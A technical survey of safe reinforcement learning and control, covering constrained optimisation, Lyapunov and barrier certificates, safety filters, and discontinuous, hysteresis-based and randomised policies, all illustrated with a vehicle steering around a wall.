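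Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that most networks in the literature output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution. A single Gaussian cannot put half its probability on left and half on right, but a mixture like the one in MUPO can.

In their experiment, an agent on a grid can reach its goal over a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The trained agent took the safe bridge, but the best randomised policy under this constraint would cross the unsafe bridge in about one run in 100, because the constraint allows this and it earns more reward. The duality gap almost vanished when the researchers solved the penalised problem exactly at each step, and it grew when they made the agent treat larger groups of states alike.

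### From an average to a probability

A controller can also satisfy an average constraint while failing every time from some starts. In the steering example, the vehicle collides from 1 start in 166 under the ramp with L = 5. If the starts are random, the ramp satisfies the constraint "at most 1% of runs collide", but a vehicle that starts at y = 0 hits the wall every time.

Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a stronger guarantee by setting a very strict limit on the average. A run that is unsafe at any step up to T loses at least γ^T of its discounted safe time, so if the expected loss is at most δγ^T, the probability of such a run is at most δ.

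The result is useful only if some policy meets this limit, so they assume a policy whose probability of ever being unsafe is at most γ^T(1 − γ)δ. For a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, this bound is about 4 in a billion. The guarantee covers only one starting state. In the steering example, some constant policy is safe from any given start, and the difficulty arises only when the same continuous policy has to handle all of them.

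The duality theorem assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed, even if the algorithm does not know them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a range of possible transition probabilities and a nonzero duality gap. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to one value. With a range, the constraint has to hold for the worst model. That model may differ from one policy to another, so the expected totals are no longer linear in a single occupation measure.

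### Exploring with a learned model

Average constraints do not keep the system safe during training. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) aim to keep the system safe while it collects data about its own dynamics. Their method starts with a rough model and a policy that works near the target. It gathers data only where the current policy can bring the system back, then uses the data to certify a larger region.

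The certificate is a Lyapunov function v. If v decreases at every step from all states with v ≤ c, the system reaches the target from any state in this region. Because the dynamics are uncertain, the check uses an upper confidence limit on the next value of v. This limit must be below v(x) − τK at every grid point x in the region. K is the same combination of Lipschitz constants as in the grid check by Lechner and colleagues.

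K contains the policy's Lipschitz constant, so Berkenkamp and colleagues search only policies that share a fixed constant, which rules out discontinuous policies. They also assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, because otherwise a small change to the policy could lead to completely different behaviour.

The guarantee also requires the Lyapunov function v to have a non-zero gradient everywhere except at the target. Moving downhill along v therefore shrinks each certified region continuously to the target, so the region is contractible. Like the regions certified using Zubov's equation, it cannot include all the safe states around a pillar.

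In the experiment, the method trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to balance a simulated pendulum. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen over.

The experiment used narrower confidence limits than the theorem requires. In the theorem, the model's standard deviation is multiplied by a factor β that grows with the amount of data, so that the limits hold at all states at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 to learn faster, which gives high confidence only at each state separately. With thousands of grid points, the probability that at least one limit is wrong can be much higher than the probability at any single point.

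### Smoothness bounds that nobody knows

The factor β also depends on a bound on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm of the unknown part of the dynamics. An RKHS is a space of functions built from a chosen similarity measure, called a kernel. Its norm is larger for functions that are large or vary quickly. With the usual continuous kernels, every function in the space is continuous, so if the unknown part has a jump, no finite bound exists.

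SafeOpt, a widely used method from 2015, needs the same kind of bound. It tunes a policy's parameters on the real system, testing only values that its model predicts to be safe with high probability. According to *PACSBO* (2024), a norm bound that is too low may lead to unsafe tests, while one that is too high makes the method overly cautious.

The steering example shows both effects if we use a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm. Suppose the vehicle starts at y = 0 and moves sideways at a constant speed a. Its clearance from the wall's edge is |a| − 0.5, where a negative value means a collision. The true Lipschitz constant of this function is 1. A learner tests a = 0.8, measures a clearance of 0.3, and classifies every value within 0.3/L of 0.8 as safe, where L is the Lipschitz constant it assumes.

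| Assumed Lipschitz constant L | Values of a considered safe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 to 0.95 | Safe, but the learner needs more tests to expand the range |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Exactly the speeds that pass on the left |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 1 | The next test may hit the wall |

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds no practically relevant case in which realistic engineering knowledge has produced a concrete value for the norm bound. It proposes an alternative, LoSBO, that needs only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), reports that invalid norm bounds caused significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on such a bound.

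*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. Its algorithm deliberately overestimates the norm from data. The paper proves a safety guarantee for the whole procedure, whereas earlier work had guaranteed only the estimate.

No estimate from data can predict a jump that the data have not reached. Suppose the policy steers left if y ≥ b and right otherwise, and a learner tunes b for a vehicle that starts at y = 0.8. Tests at b = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 all give a clearance of 1.3, which suggests that b has no effect. At b = 0.81, the vehicle steers right and arrives at y = −0.2, inside the wall. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the clearance as a function of b has a finite norm, and here it does not. But an engineer who tunes a switching rule may not notice that this assumption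 has failed.

### Safe regions with a gap between them

In the example with constant speed a, the safe values run from 0.5 to 1 and from −1 to −0.5. A learner that starts at 0.8 and uses a valid Lipschitz constant never finds the negative safe values, however many tests it runs.

The reason is how the method accepts new values as safe. A test with clearance m shows that every value within m/L of the tested one is safe. This includes all the values between the tested one and any newly accepted one, so safe values connect each new value to an old one. Berkenkamp and colleagues expand their safe set in a similar way, from state-action pairs to their neighbours. They prove that their algorithm learns as much as an ideal learner that starts from the same safe set, but that learner cannot cross a gap between safe regions either.

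*GoSafe* (2021) points out that SafeOpt may therefore miss the best policy, and tries to reach separate safe regions. It runs an untested policy while monitoring the state, and switches to a known safe policy before the system leaves the region where the safe policy still works. If the untested policy completes its run without a switch, the learner has found a safe policy in a separate region.

This requires the system to remain able to recover for long enough. Suppose the steering vehicle tests u = −0.8 from y = 0, and its only known safe policy is "always left". That policy works as long as y + (1 − x) ≥ 0.5, which holds until x = 0.28. The policy then has to take over, and the vehicle passes on the left with no clearance. The test can therefore never finish, even though the vehicle could have passed safely on the right. A robot that can stop or reverse at any point can complete more of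 these tests.

### When the return has no slope

Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy by policy gradient, changing its parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. This requires the expected return to be differentiable in those parameters. The duality theorem does not require this, but its training algorithm assumes that reinforcement learning can nearly maximise the penalised reward for every λ.

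Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that the slope may not exist even if the dynamics, the policy and the cost are all locally Lipschitz. The problem arises when small differences between trajectories grow faster than the discount factor shrinks their importance. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ (unrelated to the price λ above) measures this growth, so that a difference δ becomes about δ·exp(λt) after t steps. Its effect on the discounted cost is about δ·exp(λt)·γ^t, which grows over time if

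λ > −log γ.

For γ = 0.99, this means that differences grow by more than about 1% per step.

The states are bounded, so the difference stops growing after about log(1/δ)/λ steps. The discounted cost from then on is proportional to γ raised to that number of steps, which equals δ^α with α = −log γ/λ. Because α is less than 1, the change in cost divided by δ can grow without limit as δ shrinks, as the slope of the square root does near zero.

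In one of their examples, setting the policy's parameter to 2 makes the state double at each step until it reaches 1 or −1. The cost at each step is the distance from zero. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost is 0 when the state starts at exactly zero, but about 1.4 when it starts at one millionth. The highest possible total is 10.

The theorem describes only the worst case, so the return can still have a slope when λ > −log γ. For example, Wang and colleagues note that a constant cost always gives a smooth return. They therefore estimated the roughness in simulations by randomly changing the policy parameters by a small amount σ and measuring the variance of the return. For a Lipschitz return, the variance shrinks at least as fast as σ². The measured power of σ was 1.98 for a pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43. For a one-legged hopper, the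 return was almost a straight line over a small range of parameters at γ = 0.8, but very irregular at γ = 0.99, a common choice.

These simulations summed only the first 1,000 steps, and according to the paper's own analysis, a finite sum has a slope if the dynamics are differentiable. The plots therefore cannot prove that no slope exists, but they do show that the return is too irregular for gradient steps of practical size.

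The steering example also ends after a fixed time, but its slopes can be very large. If we shift the centre of the ramp with L = 10 by one millionth, a vehicle that starts at y = 0 arrives about 0.022 further to one side, which is 22,000 times the shift.

With a true switching rule, the slope of a single run can be misleading. If the rule switches at b instead of zero, with b between 0.5 and 1, vehicles that start between 0.5 and b collide. They make up (b − 0.5)/2 of all starts, so reducing b makes the policy safer. But for almost every start, a tiny change in b does not change the arrival position. An algorithm that differentiates individual runs and averages the results would get a slope of zero and leave b unchanged. Estimating the slope from randomised actions avoids this problem.

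### Training behind a safety filter

A safety filter can keep the system safe even if the gradient is useless. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the filter need not prevent the policy from performing as well as it could.

They assume a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. An action counts as safe if it keeps the system in the largest set of states from which the system can remain safe forever. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe, so the best filtered policy performs as well as the best safe policy.

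In the theorem, the filter and the policy only need to be measurable, a technical condition that allows jumps. Neither has to be continuous, and the safe-action set does not have to be convex. In the steering example, a perfect filter makes even a network that always outputs u = 0 safe. The filter by Zhang and colleagues did this too, but the perfect filter intervenes only at the edge of the triangle of doomed states.

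Continuity still matters for performance. Suppose the cost is the square of the sideways speed, added up over the run. From y = 0, the optimal safe plan is to move at a constant speed of 0.5 to either side, with a cost of 0.25. Driving straight to the tip and then steering at full speed has a cost of 0.5. The filter does not correct this second plan, because driving straight is still safe before the tip. The optimal policy must jump at y = 0 from the beginning, so a continuous network can approximate it but not match it near the centre. The theorem compares all measurable policies, including some that a given network cannot represent.

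The convergence result has a similar limit. An algorithm that converges on every task with bounded rewards and fixed transition probabilities also converges with the filter in place. But some convergence proofs also assume smooth dynamics, and a filter whose output jumps can make smooth dynamics discontinuous for the learner.

In the experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal among four pillars or follow a circle inside a square wall. A filter that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before allowing each action had no violations in five training runs on each task. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety had some violations, but fewer than the two unfiltered baselines. Both filters achieved final returns at least as high as the baselines did with the same amount of training.

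The simulation-based filter works because the car can stop, and a stationary car is safe. But it rejects safe actions if its fallback policy cannot recover from them, so it is not proven to be perfect. The steering vehicle cannot stop, and with "always left" as its only fallback, the filter could not protect a vehicle that starts below y = −0.5.

### What the learner sees of the filter

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of training a policy with a filter that projects each proposed action onto the nearest safe one. The algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment, or treat it as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. They prove that the best achievable return is the same either way.

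They assume that the safe-action set is convex, so that the nearest safe action is unique. They call this mild because engineers commonly use a convex set that lies inside the true safe set. At the tip of the triangle, where the safe actions are −1 and 1, a convex set of safe actions can contain only one of them. The designer then has to decide which side the vehicle passes on, and that choice must switch somewhere between the upper and lower edges of the triangle, so the jump is now in the definition of the safe set.

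Projection also hides information from the learner, an effect called action aliasing. If the safe actions are those with u ≤ 0.5, the filter maps proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.5, so both earn the same return. If the filter is part of the environment, the learned estimate of the return should be flat between these proposals. If it is part of the policy, the filter's derivative with respect to the proposal is exactly zero there. With several action components, the derivative is zero only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

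The usual remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the proposed action and the filtered action. This can backfire if the set of safe actions is not convex. Suppose the safe actions are u ≤ −0.5, which passes on the right, and u ≥ 0.5, which passes on the left, and passing on the right is better. If the proposal is 0.1, the filter outputs 0.5, and the penalty pulls the proposal towards 0.5 and away from the better side.

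Markgraf and colleagues tested both approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With TD3, an algorithm that trains deterministic policies, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. After they added penalties to both approaches, differentiating through the filter did at least as well on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. With A2C, an algorithm that trains randomised policies, the basic versions of the two approaches make identical updates.

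### Backup policies and a remembered choice

A filter with several fallback policies doesn't need a convex set chosen in advance. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) starts with several small regions, called backup sets, and a policy for each that keeps the system inside it. At every state, the method simulates all the backup policies for a fixed time. The state is safe if at least one policy reaches its backup set without a violation.

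The barrier function h combines these simulations into a smooth approximation of the best safety margin. While h is large enough and some action satisfies the barrier condition, the controller uses a filtered version of the learned policy. As the state gets closer to danger, the controller gradually mixes in an average of the backup actions, weighted by their margins. Once the state reaches a switching boundary, the controller selects a single backup policy and keeps that choice until the state returns to the boundary.

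In the steering example, the backup policies could be "always left" and "always right". At y = 0 they have equal margins, so their average is u = 0 and the vehicle may drive straight towards the wall. This is safe because the controller stops averaging while the vehicle can still pass the wall on either side, and then commits to one side.

Rabiee and Safari prove that the control is continuous except at the switching boundary, and that the system stays safe if it starts with a working backup policy. However, their definition of an invariant set requires a locally Lipschitz policy that keeps the system inside the set. With the two steering policies, the safe states lie on both sides of the wall and no such policy exists, so the set of safe states does not meet their definition, although their switching controller can keep the system there.

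The method also trains a neural network as an additional backup policy to enlarge the region it can certify. Inside each backup set, the original backup policy replaces the network's output, with a smooth transition around the edge. This requires the backup sets to be disjoint, so that the network is never blended with more than one original policy at a time. The resulting policy is continuous outside the backup sets, so in the steering example it would still fail from some starting states, but the original backup policies cover those states.

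Rabiee and Safari tested the method on a pendulum with backup sets around 0 and 1.57 radians from upright. The highest reward was at 0.8 radians, which the original backup policies could not certify as safe. After 100 training episodes, the learned backup policy had extended the certified region to include that angle. Training without a filter caused several violations, but training with one caused none, whether the filter used only the original backup policies or also the learned one. Adding the learned policy also led to a higher return than using the original policies alone.

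## Discontinuous, hybrid and randomised policies: which guarantees survive

A policy that jumps at y = 0 steers every vehicle past the wall. But most safety proofs assume that the closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)) has exactly one trajectory from each state, and if the policy jumps, some states may have none. In Sontag's example, a system moves left at speed 1 when x ≥ 0 and right at speed 1 when x < 0. From x = 0 it has to move left, but anywhere left of 0 it has to move right, so no path starting at 0 satisfies the equation.

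### Two meanings of a solution

Under Filippov's definition, which allows averaged velocities at a jump, Sontag's system can rest at x = 0, because zero is an average of −1 and 1.

The alternative is sample-and-hold, in which the controller updates its action at intervals, as a computer does. The solutions are the limits of these sampled trajectories as the time between updates shrinks to zero. In Sontag's example, the sampled system jitters around zero, and the jitter shrinks with the time between updates, so the limit again stays at zero.

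In the steering example, the two definitions give different answers about safety. Under the switching rule, a sampled vehicle that starts at y = 0 steers left at the first update. It is then left of centre, so it keeps steering left and passes the wall at y = 1, however often the controller updates. Under Filippov's definition, the sideways speed at y = 0 can be anything from −1 to 1, including 0, so in one of the solutions from y = 0 the vehicle drives straight into the wall.

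Moving the switch or adding more switches does not remove this solution. Filippov's averaging turns a policy into a map from states to intervals of actions, and Lipschitz policies can approximate that map as closely as we like. Some solution therefore ends at y = 0, as with policies that are continuous but not Lipschitz.

### When a stabilising policy must exist

A system is asymptotically controllable if every starting state has some schedule of actions that brings the system to the target without a large detour and without unbounded actions near the target. Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues (1997) proved in *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization* that every such system has a stabilising policy, which may be discontinuous. The nonholonomic integrator therefore has such a policy, although it fails Brockett's test.

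The theorem uses sample-and-hold. For any outer distance K and inner distance ε, there is an update interval short enough that every trajectory starting within K of the target ends up within ε of it and stays there. *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds* (Malisoff, 2004) extended the theorem to smooth curved spaces, such as a circle.

The policy comes from a control Lyapunov function V that is continuous but may have kinks. The proof smooths V slightly and then picks the action that makes the smoothed function fall fastest. Sontag illustrates this with

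x₁' = (x₁² − x₂²)u, x₂' = 2x₁x₂u,

which moves in either direction along circles that touch the x₁-axis at the target, the origin. A suitable function is

V = (x₁² + x₂²)/(√(x₁² + x₂²) + |x₁|).

On the circle of radius 1 above the axis, V is 2 at the top, (0, 2), and about 0.83 halfway down on either side, at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). V therefore falls in both directions from the top, where it has a kink. The resulting policy moves clockwise on the right and anticlockwise on the left, and the choice of direction at the top is arbitrary.

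A network also needs enough layers to represent such policies. *Feedback stabilization using two-hidden-layer nets* (Sontag, 1992) shows that two hidden layers of threshold units, whose output jumps between two values, are enough to stabilise nonlinear systems, but one is not enough in general. One hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, but a stabilising policy has to solve an inverse problem, which means finding an action that produces a desired result, and the solution may have to be discontinuous.

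One layer can fall short, probably because each of its units switches along an entire straight line in the plane. If the output is only a sum of these units, a jump between left and right behind a pillar continues at the same size in front of it. A second hidden layer can confine the jump to one side. The steering rule needs only one threshold unit, because switching along the whole line y = 0 does no harm.

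Brockett's condition applies again when a discontinuous policy's trajectories are defined in Filippov's sense. Ryan (2002) proves this in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Feedback Controlled Systems* for policies that assign a convex set of actions to each state, as Filippov's averaging does where a policy jumps. If every trajectory under such a policy converges to some bounded set, the velocities that the system can produce must include every sufficiently small vector. The nonholonomic integrator cannot produce the velocity (0, 0, ε), so no such policy can make all its trajectories converge to any bounded set. The smooth policy of Jongeneel and colleagues that stabilises a circle is consistent with this, because states with x₁ = x₂ = 0 never reach the circle.

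Ryan assumes that a convex set of actions always produces a convex set of velocities. The earlier system x' = u with |u| = 1 fails Brockett's test, but a switching rule stabilises it. Ryan's theorem does not cover this system because its two actions, 1 and −1, do not form a convex set.

### Policies that change with time

Coron, Praly and Teel (1995) describe two main ways to stabilise systems that no continuous policy π(x) can stabilise. One is a discontinuous policy, and the other is a continuous policy π(t, x) that varies periodically with time.

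Sontag explains the second with a system that has one state variable:

x' = x·((u − 1)² − (x − 1))·((u + 1)² + (x − 2)).

To approach the target at x = 0, the system needs an action between 0 and 2 when x = 2 and between −2 and 0 when x = 1. For every x between 1 and 2, the action u = 0 moves the system away from the target. A continuous policy has to output u = 0 somewhere in this range, which creates an interval that the system cannot cross.

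A time-varying policy can move the bad interval back and forth. While the interval moves slowly towards the target, states on its far side follow it. The interval then moves quickly outwards past these states, pushing them back only briefly. They are then on the side of the interval nearer the target and can continue to it.

Sontag reports that Coron proved a general result of this kind for systems without drift, which stand still when all actions are zero. In the nonholonomic integrator, for example, the policy can move x₁ and x₂ around small loops. Loops in one direction raise x₃, and loops in the other lower it. If the loops shrink to nothing as x₃ approaches zero, the policy can reverse their direction there without a jump.

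This works because all states must reach the same target. It does not help in the steering example, where the outermost starting points must pass on opposite sides of the wall.

### Measurement error at the switch

A sampled vehicle with the switching rule avoids the wall as long as the controller correctly measures which side of the centre the vehicle is on. Suppose the measured position can be wrong by up to ε. When the vehicle is less than ε to the left of centre, the error can make it appear to be on the right, and the controller steers right. After the vehicle crosses the centre, the opposite error makes the controller steer left. With fast updates, these errors keep the vehicle near y = 0 until it hits the wall.

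With ε = 0.1, such errors can cause a collision from every start within 0.1 of the centre, which is one start in ten. The ramp with L = 10 can also lead to a collision from all of these starts, because an error that always makes the vehicle appear to be at y = 0 keeps it driving straight ahead. Without measurement error, the ramp leads to a collision from only one start in 4,000.

The straight Filippov solution therefore describes a real risk. However small ε is, errors can make a sampled vehicle follow that path closely if it updates often enough.

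Random errors are less dangerous. Suppose each measurement has an independent error drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1. At a position y within 0.1 of the centre, the controller steers left with probability (y + 0.1)/0.2, so the average sideways speed is 10y, as it is for the ramp with L = 10. But chance differences between left and right steps usually carry the vehicle away from the centre in time to avoid the wall. From y = 0, it hits the wall in about 0.6% of runs if it updates every 0.01 units of time. Updating every 0.001 units raises this to 2.7%, because smaller steps average out more of the randomness.

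Slower updates can remove the problem, even with worst-case errors. If the controller updates every 0.25 units of time, a vehicle that starts within 0.1 of the centre is at least 0.15 from it after the first step. An error of 0.1 is then too small to put the vehicle on the wrong side, so the vehicle keeps moving away from the centre and passes the wall at least 0.9 from it. Sontag gives a more general result. A suitable discontinuous policy tolerates errors that are small enough relative to the shortest time between updates, provided the updates are frequent enough to stabilise the system.

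Even a discontinuous policy needs a smooth certificate if it has to tolerate small measurement errors at arbitrarily fast update rates. Sontag states that such a policy exists exactly when the system has a continuously differentiable control Lyapunov function V. The slope of V barely changes between the measured state and the true one, so an action that reduces V at one also reduces it at the other. If V had a kink, the slopes on its two sides could require opposite actions.

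For control-affine systems, this condition also implies that there is a policy that is smooth everywhere except perhaps at the target. For other systems, a discontinuous policy may be necessary and still tolerate errors. Sontag's example is

x₁' = u₂u₃, x₂' = u₁u₃, x₃' = u₁u₂.

At every nonzero state, some action reduces V = x₁² + x₂² + x₃². For instance, u = (0, 1, −1) reduces it when x₁ is positive. But the system fails Brockett's test because it cannot produce a velocity whose first entry is zero and whose other two entries are both nonzero.

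### A learned policy that remembers its side

Reinforcement learning can produce this failure even when nobody has designed a switch into the controller. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) demonstrates it with two standard algorithms and measurement noise of magnitude 0.1.

In the first task, a point moves around a circle and has to reach a target on the right. A policy trained with PPO learned to move the point clockwise on the upper half and anticlockwise on the lower half. In the simulation with noise, the point reached the target from two of three starts. From the third, directly opposite the target, it was still near its starting position after 4 seconds.

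The second task is nearly the same as the steering example, with x' = 1 and y' = u, but the vehicle must also reach a target behind the obstacle. A deep Q-network (DQN) chose the best-scoring sideways speed from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. With noise, the vehicle passed the obstacle when starting from y = 0.15 and y = −0.15 but crashed into it when starting from y = 0.

Their remedy, HyRL, adds hysteresis to the learned policy:

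1. Train a policy in the usual way and find the critical states, where trajectories separate in opposite directions.
2. Divide the state space into two regions at the critical states. Each region keeps the part of the policy that moves the system in one direction.
3. Extend each region past the critical states by simulating the system backwards in time, so that the two regions overlap.
4. Retrain a separate policy for each extended region, starting from the original one.
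5. Remember which policy is in use, and switch only when the measured state leaves its region.

Neither retrained policy has to learn a jump, because each covers only one direction. With 0.5 seconds of backward simulation on the circle, the extended regions overlapped by 0.26π radians.

De Priester and colleagues compared HyRL with the original policies from five starts per task, with the remembered policy initially set to either direction. HyRL reached the target every time, while the original policies again failed near the critical states. These are a few simulated trajectories, and the paper reports no failure rate over many runs.

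They require the overlap to be wider than the magnitude of the noise. For the obstacle task, they infer from the trajectories that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide, which is more than the noise magnitude of 0.1. This is not enough to prove safety if errors can reach 0.1 in either direction. If the overlap runs from −0.055 to 0.055, a vehicle at y = 0 can appear to be at −0.1 and then at 0.1, so errors can trigger a switch each way and hold the vehicle at the centre. To prevent this, the overlap must be more than twice as wide as the largest error.

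### Hysteresis in the steering example

We can check this condition with a largest error of 0.1 and a switching threshold of 0.15. In left mode the vehicle steers fully left, and it changes to right mode only if the measured y falls below −0.15. In right mode it steers fully right, and it changes back only if the measured y exceeds 0.15.

The vehicle can change from left mode to right mode only if its true position is below −0.05. It then moves further right, so its measured position can never exceed 0.05, which is well below the 0.15 needed to change back. The same argument works in the other direction, so the vehicle changes mode at most once.

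The vehicle clears the wall from every starting position, even if the initial mode is arbitrary. If it starts in left mode to the right of y = −0.25, it changes mode immediately, because its measured position is below −0.15 whatever the measurement error. If it starts in left mode at y = −0.25, errors can keep it in that mode for the whole run, and it passes the wall at y = 0.75. Errors can also delay the change until the vehicle reaches y = −0.05, after 0.2 units of time, and it then passes the wall at y = −0.85. The smallest clearance is therefore 0.25. Choosing the initial mode by the sign of the first measurement raises the smallest clearance to 0.4.

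If the vehicle starts near a threshold, a tiny error can still change which side of the wall it ends up on. This does no harm because the vehicle can reach either side from there and reverses its choice at most once.

Sontag describes a controller with more detailed memory, which works for every asymptotically controllable system. The controller uses an internal model to predict the state, compares the prediction with the noisy measurements from time to time, and resets its internal state only if the two differ substantially.

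### Choosing left or right at random

A random choice also works only if the controller remembers it. Suppose the vehicle starts at y = 0 and chooses left or right with equal probability every 0.01 units of time, whatever its position. It makes 100 steps of 0.01, so its total displacement has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. To clear the wall, it has to end up at least 0.5 to either side, so at least 75 of the 100 steps must go the same way, which happens in about one run in 1.8 million. Choosing more often makes the path closer to a straight line into the wall. If the vehicle chooses once and keeps that choice, it passes at y = 1 or y = −1.

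The combined policy in the discussion of constrained reinforcement learning did not need separate memory, because the position after the first step showed which side the policy had chosen. Measurement error makes the position an unreliable record of that choice. MUPO's mixture does not provide memory either, because the policy always takes the more probable action at the current state.

If the vehicle remembers its random draw, the probability of choosing left can vary continuously with the starting position. Suppose this probability rises linearly from 0 at a measured position of −0.3 to 1 at 0.3, which gives a Lipschitz constant of about 1.7. With measurement errors of up to 0.1, the vehicle chooses at random only if its true position is within 0.4 of the centre, and either choice then clears the wall by at least 0.1. Continuity rules out a safe policy only when each start leads to a single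 outcome, whereas here a small change in the start only slightly changes the odds of two safe outcomes.

| Policy | Starts that collide with exact measurements | Starts that errors of up to 0.1 can make collide | Condition for tolerating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp with L = 10 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10 | Not applicable |
| Switch at y = 0, updated every 0.01 | None | 1 in 10 | Not met at this update rate |
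| Switch at y = 0, updated every 0.25 | None | None | Each step is longer than twice the error |
| Hysteresis with threshold 0.15 | None | None | The threshold is larger than the error |
| One random choice, kept | None | None | Both sides are within reach wherever the choice is random |

### Proofs for policies with memory

A controller with a remembered mode is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes. The physical state moves continuously while it is in a flow set, and the mode changes when the state is in a jump set. Murillo-González and Poveda list the standard conditions under which a limit of solutions is again a solution:

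- The flow set and the jump set are closed.
- The possible velocities are bounded near each state and form a convex set. A limit of possible velocities at nearby states must also be possible at the state itself.
- The possible results of a mode change meet the same requirements, except that they need not be convex.

These conditions make robustness proofs possible because they keep trajectories with very small errors close to trajectories without errors. A policy that is continuous in each mode automatically satisfies the second condition, since a single velocity is a convex set. This still assumes continuity, but only within each mode.

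The flow set and the jump set are both closed, so they share their boundary. In left mode, for example, the measured position −0.15 belongs to both. The vehicle may either stay in left mode or change mode at that position, and the proof must cover both possibilities.

For a hybrid system, Nagumo's boundary condition has two parts. The velocity in each mode must not point out of that mode's safe set, and every mode change must lead to a state that is safe in the new mode. The first part still needs a bound, such as a Lipschitz constant, to cover all solutions. Maghenem and Sanfelice prove their invariance conditions for hybrid systems.

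In the steering example, the two barriers from the discussion of safety filters are now sufficient. They are h₁ = y + 0.5 − x for passing on the left and h₂ = −y + 0.5 − x for passing on the right. The earlier filter failed at the tip of the triangle because one action had to satisfy both conditions. With memory, only the barrier for the current mode matters:

1. Choose the first mode by the sign of the first measurement. A vehicle that starts in left mode then has y ≥ −0.1, so h₁ is at least 0.4.
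2. In left mode, h₁' = u − 1 = 0, so h₁ stays constant.
3. A change to right mode requires y < −0.05. Since y = y₀ + x in left mode, this can happen only before x = 0.05, when h₂ is greater than 0.5.
4. In right mode, h₂' = −u − 1 = 0, so h₂ stays constant too. By symmetry, a vehicle that starts in right mode is also safe.

Both barriers are linear and each mode's velocity is constant, so the proof involves no kinks or jumps. The new assumptions are a known limit on the measurement error, a correct memory and a limit on the number of mode changes. The last matters because a hybrid system may otherwise change mode infinitely often in a finite time, which the argument about thresholds rules out here.

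Without memory, we could use the non-smooth barrier |y| + 0.5 − x, the larger of h₁ and h₂, but it does not prove that the switching rule is safe for all Filippov solutions. At y = 0 the average velocity can point straight ahead, and the barrier then falls at rate 1, even at the tip of the triangle, where it is zero. The proof should fail here, because small measurement errors can produce nearly the same path.

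A verifier can also work mode by mode. Suppose the controller updates every 0.1 units of time and the vehicle starts within 0.1 of the centre. After one step in left mode, the vehicle lies between y = 0 and y = 0.2. Every possible measurement is then above −0.15, so the mode cannot change, and the verifier can follow this interval until it reaches the wall between 0.9 and 1.1. Right mode works the same way.

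With the bare switching rule, the verifier has to allow both actions whenever the vehicle is within 0.1 of the centre. The possible positions still include y = 0 at the wall, so splitting by action no longer gives a proof.

The two policies that HyRL trains would suit such a check, because each is a separate network and neither has to represent the jump. De Priester and colleagues test them only in simulation. Rabiee and Safari's more recent method also stores a choice, and their learned backup policy can be one of the options.

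### Steering from camera images

Murillo-González and Poveda apply hybrid control to a vehicle that uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The network's errors may not average out like random noise. For example, it might swap left and right within 0.05 of the centre, so that a vehicle at y = 0.03 appears to be at −0.03. The error would never exceed 0.1, but a controller with the bare switching rule would steer every vehicle in this strip back towards the centre and into the wall. With the threshold of 0.15, these estimates would never trigger a change of mode.

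The controller has two modes, each with its own function, V₁ or V₂. Each function becomes infinite at the edge of a region that excludes the obstacle, and its slope is zero only at the target. The vehicle moves downhill on the current function. In the simulations, it can change mode once the current function's value is at least 1.01 times the other's, and must do so before the ratio exceeds 1.1. Each change therefore reduces the value of the function in use by at least about 1%. Since this value also falls between changes, the vehicle approaches the target and cannot switch back and forth forever.

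One proof guarantees that a vehicle using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images avoids an obstacle and comes within any chosen distance of its target, provided the estimates are accurate enough. The bound on the estimation error assumes that the network's error, as a function of the vehicle's position, has a Lipschitz constant L. At any position, the error is then at most the error at a training image plus L times the distance to where the camera took that image.

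Suppose the error is at most 0.05 at every training image and L is 0.5. To keep the error at most 0.1 everywhere, every position must be within 0.1 of a training image. A square with sides of length 20 then needs about 20,000 images on a regular grid. A larger L requires a finer grid, as in policy verification.

The theorem states that a suitable network and training set exist, assuming that enough data can always produce one. It does not show that a particular trained network meets the bound. It also treats the image as a function of position alone, so the model excludes clouds that block part of the view. The proof covers a single obstacle that fits inside a circle far enough from the target, and a vehicle that can move in any direction.

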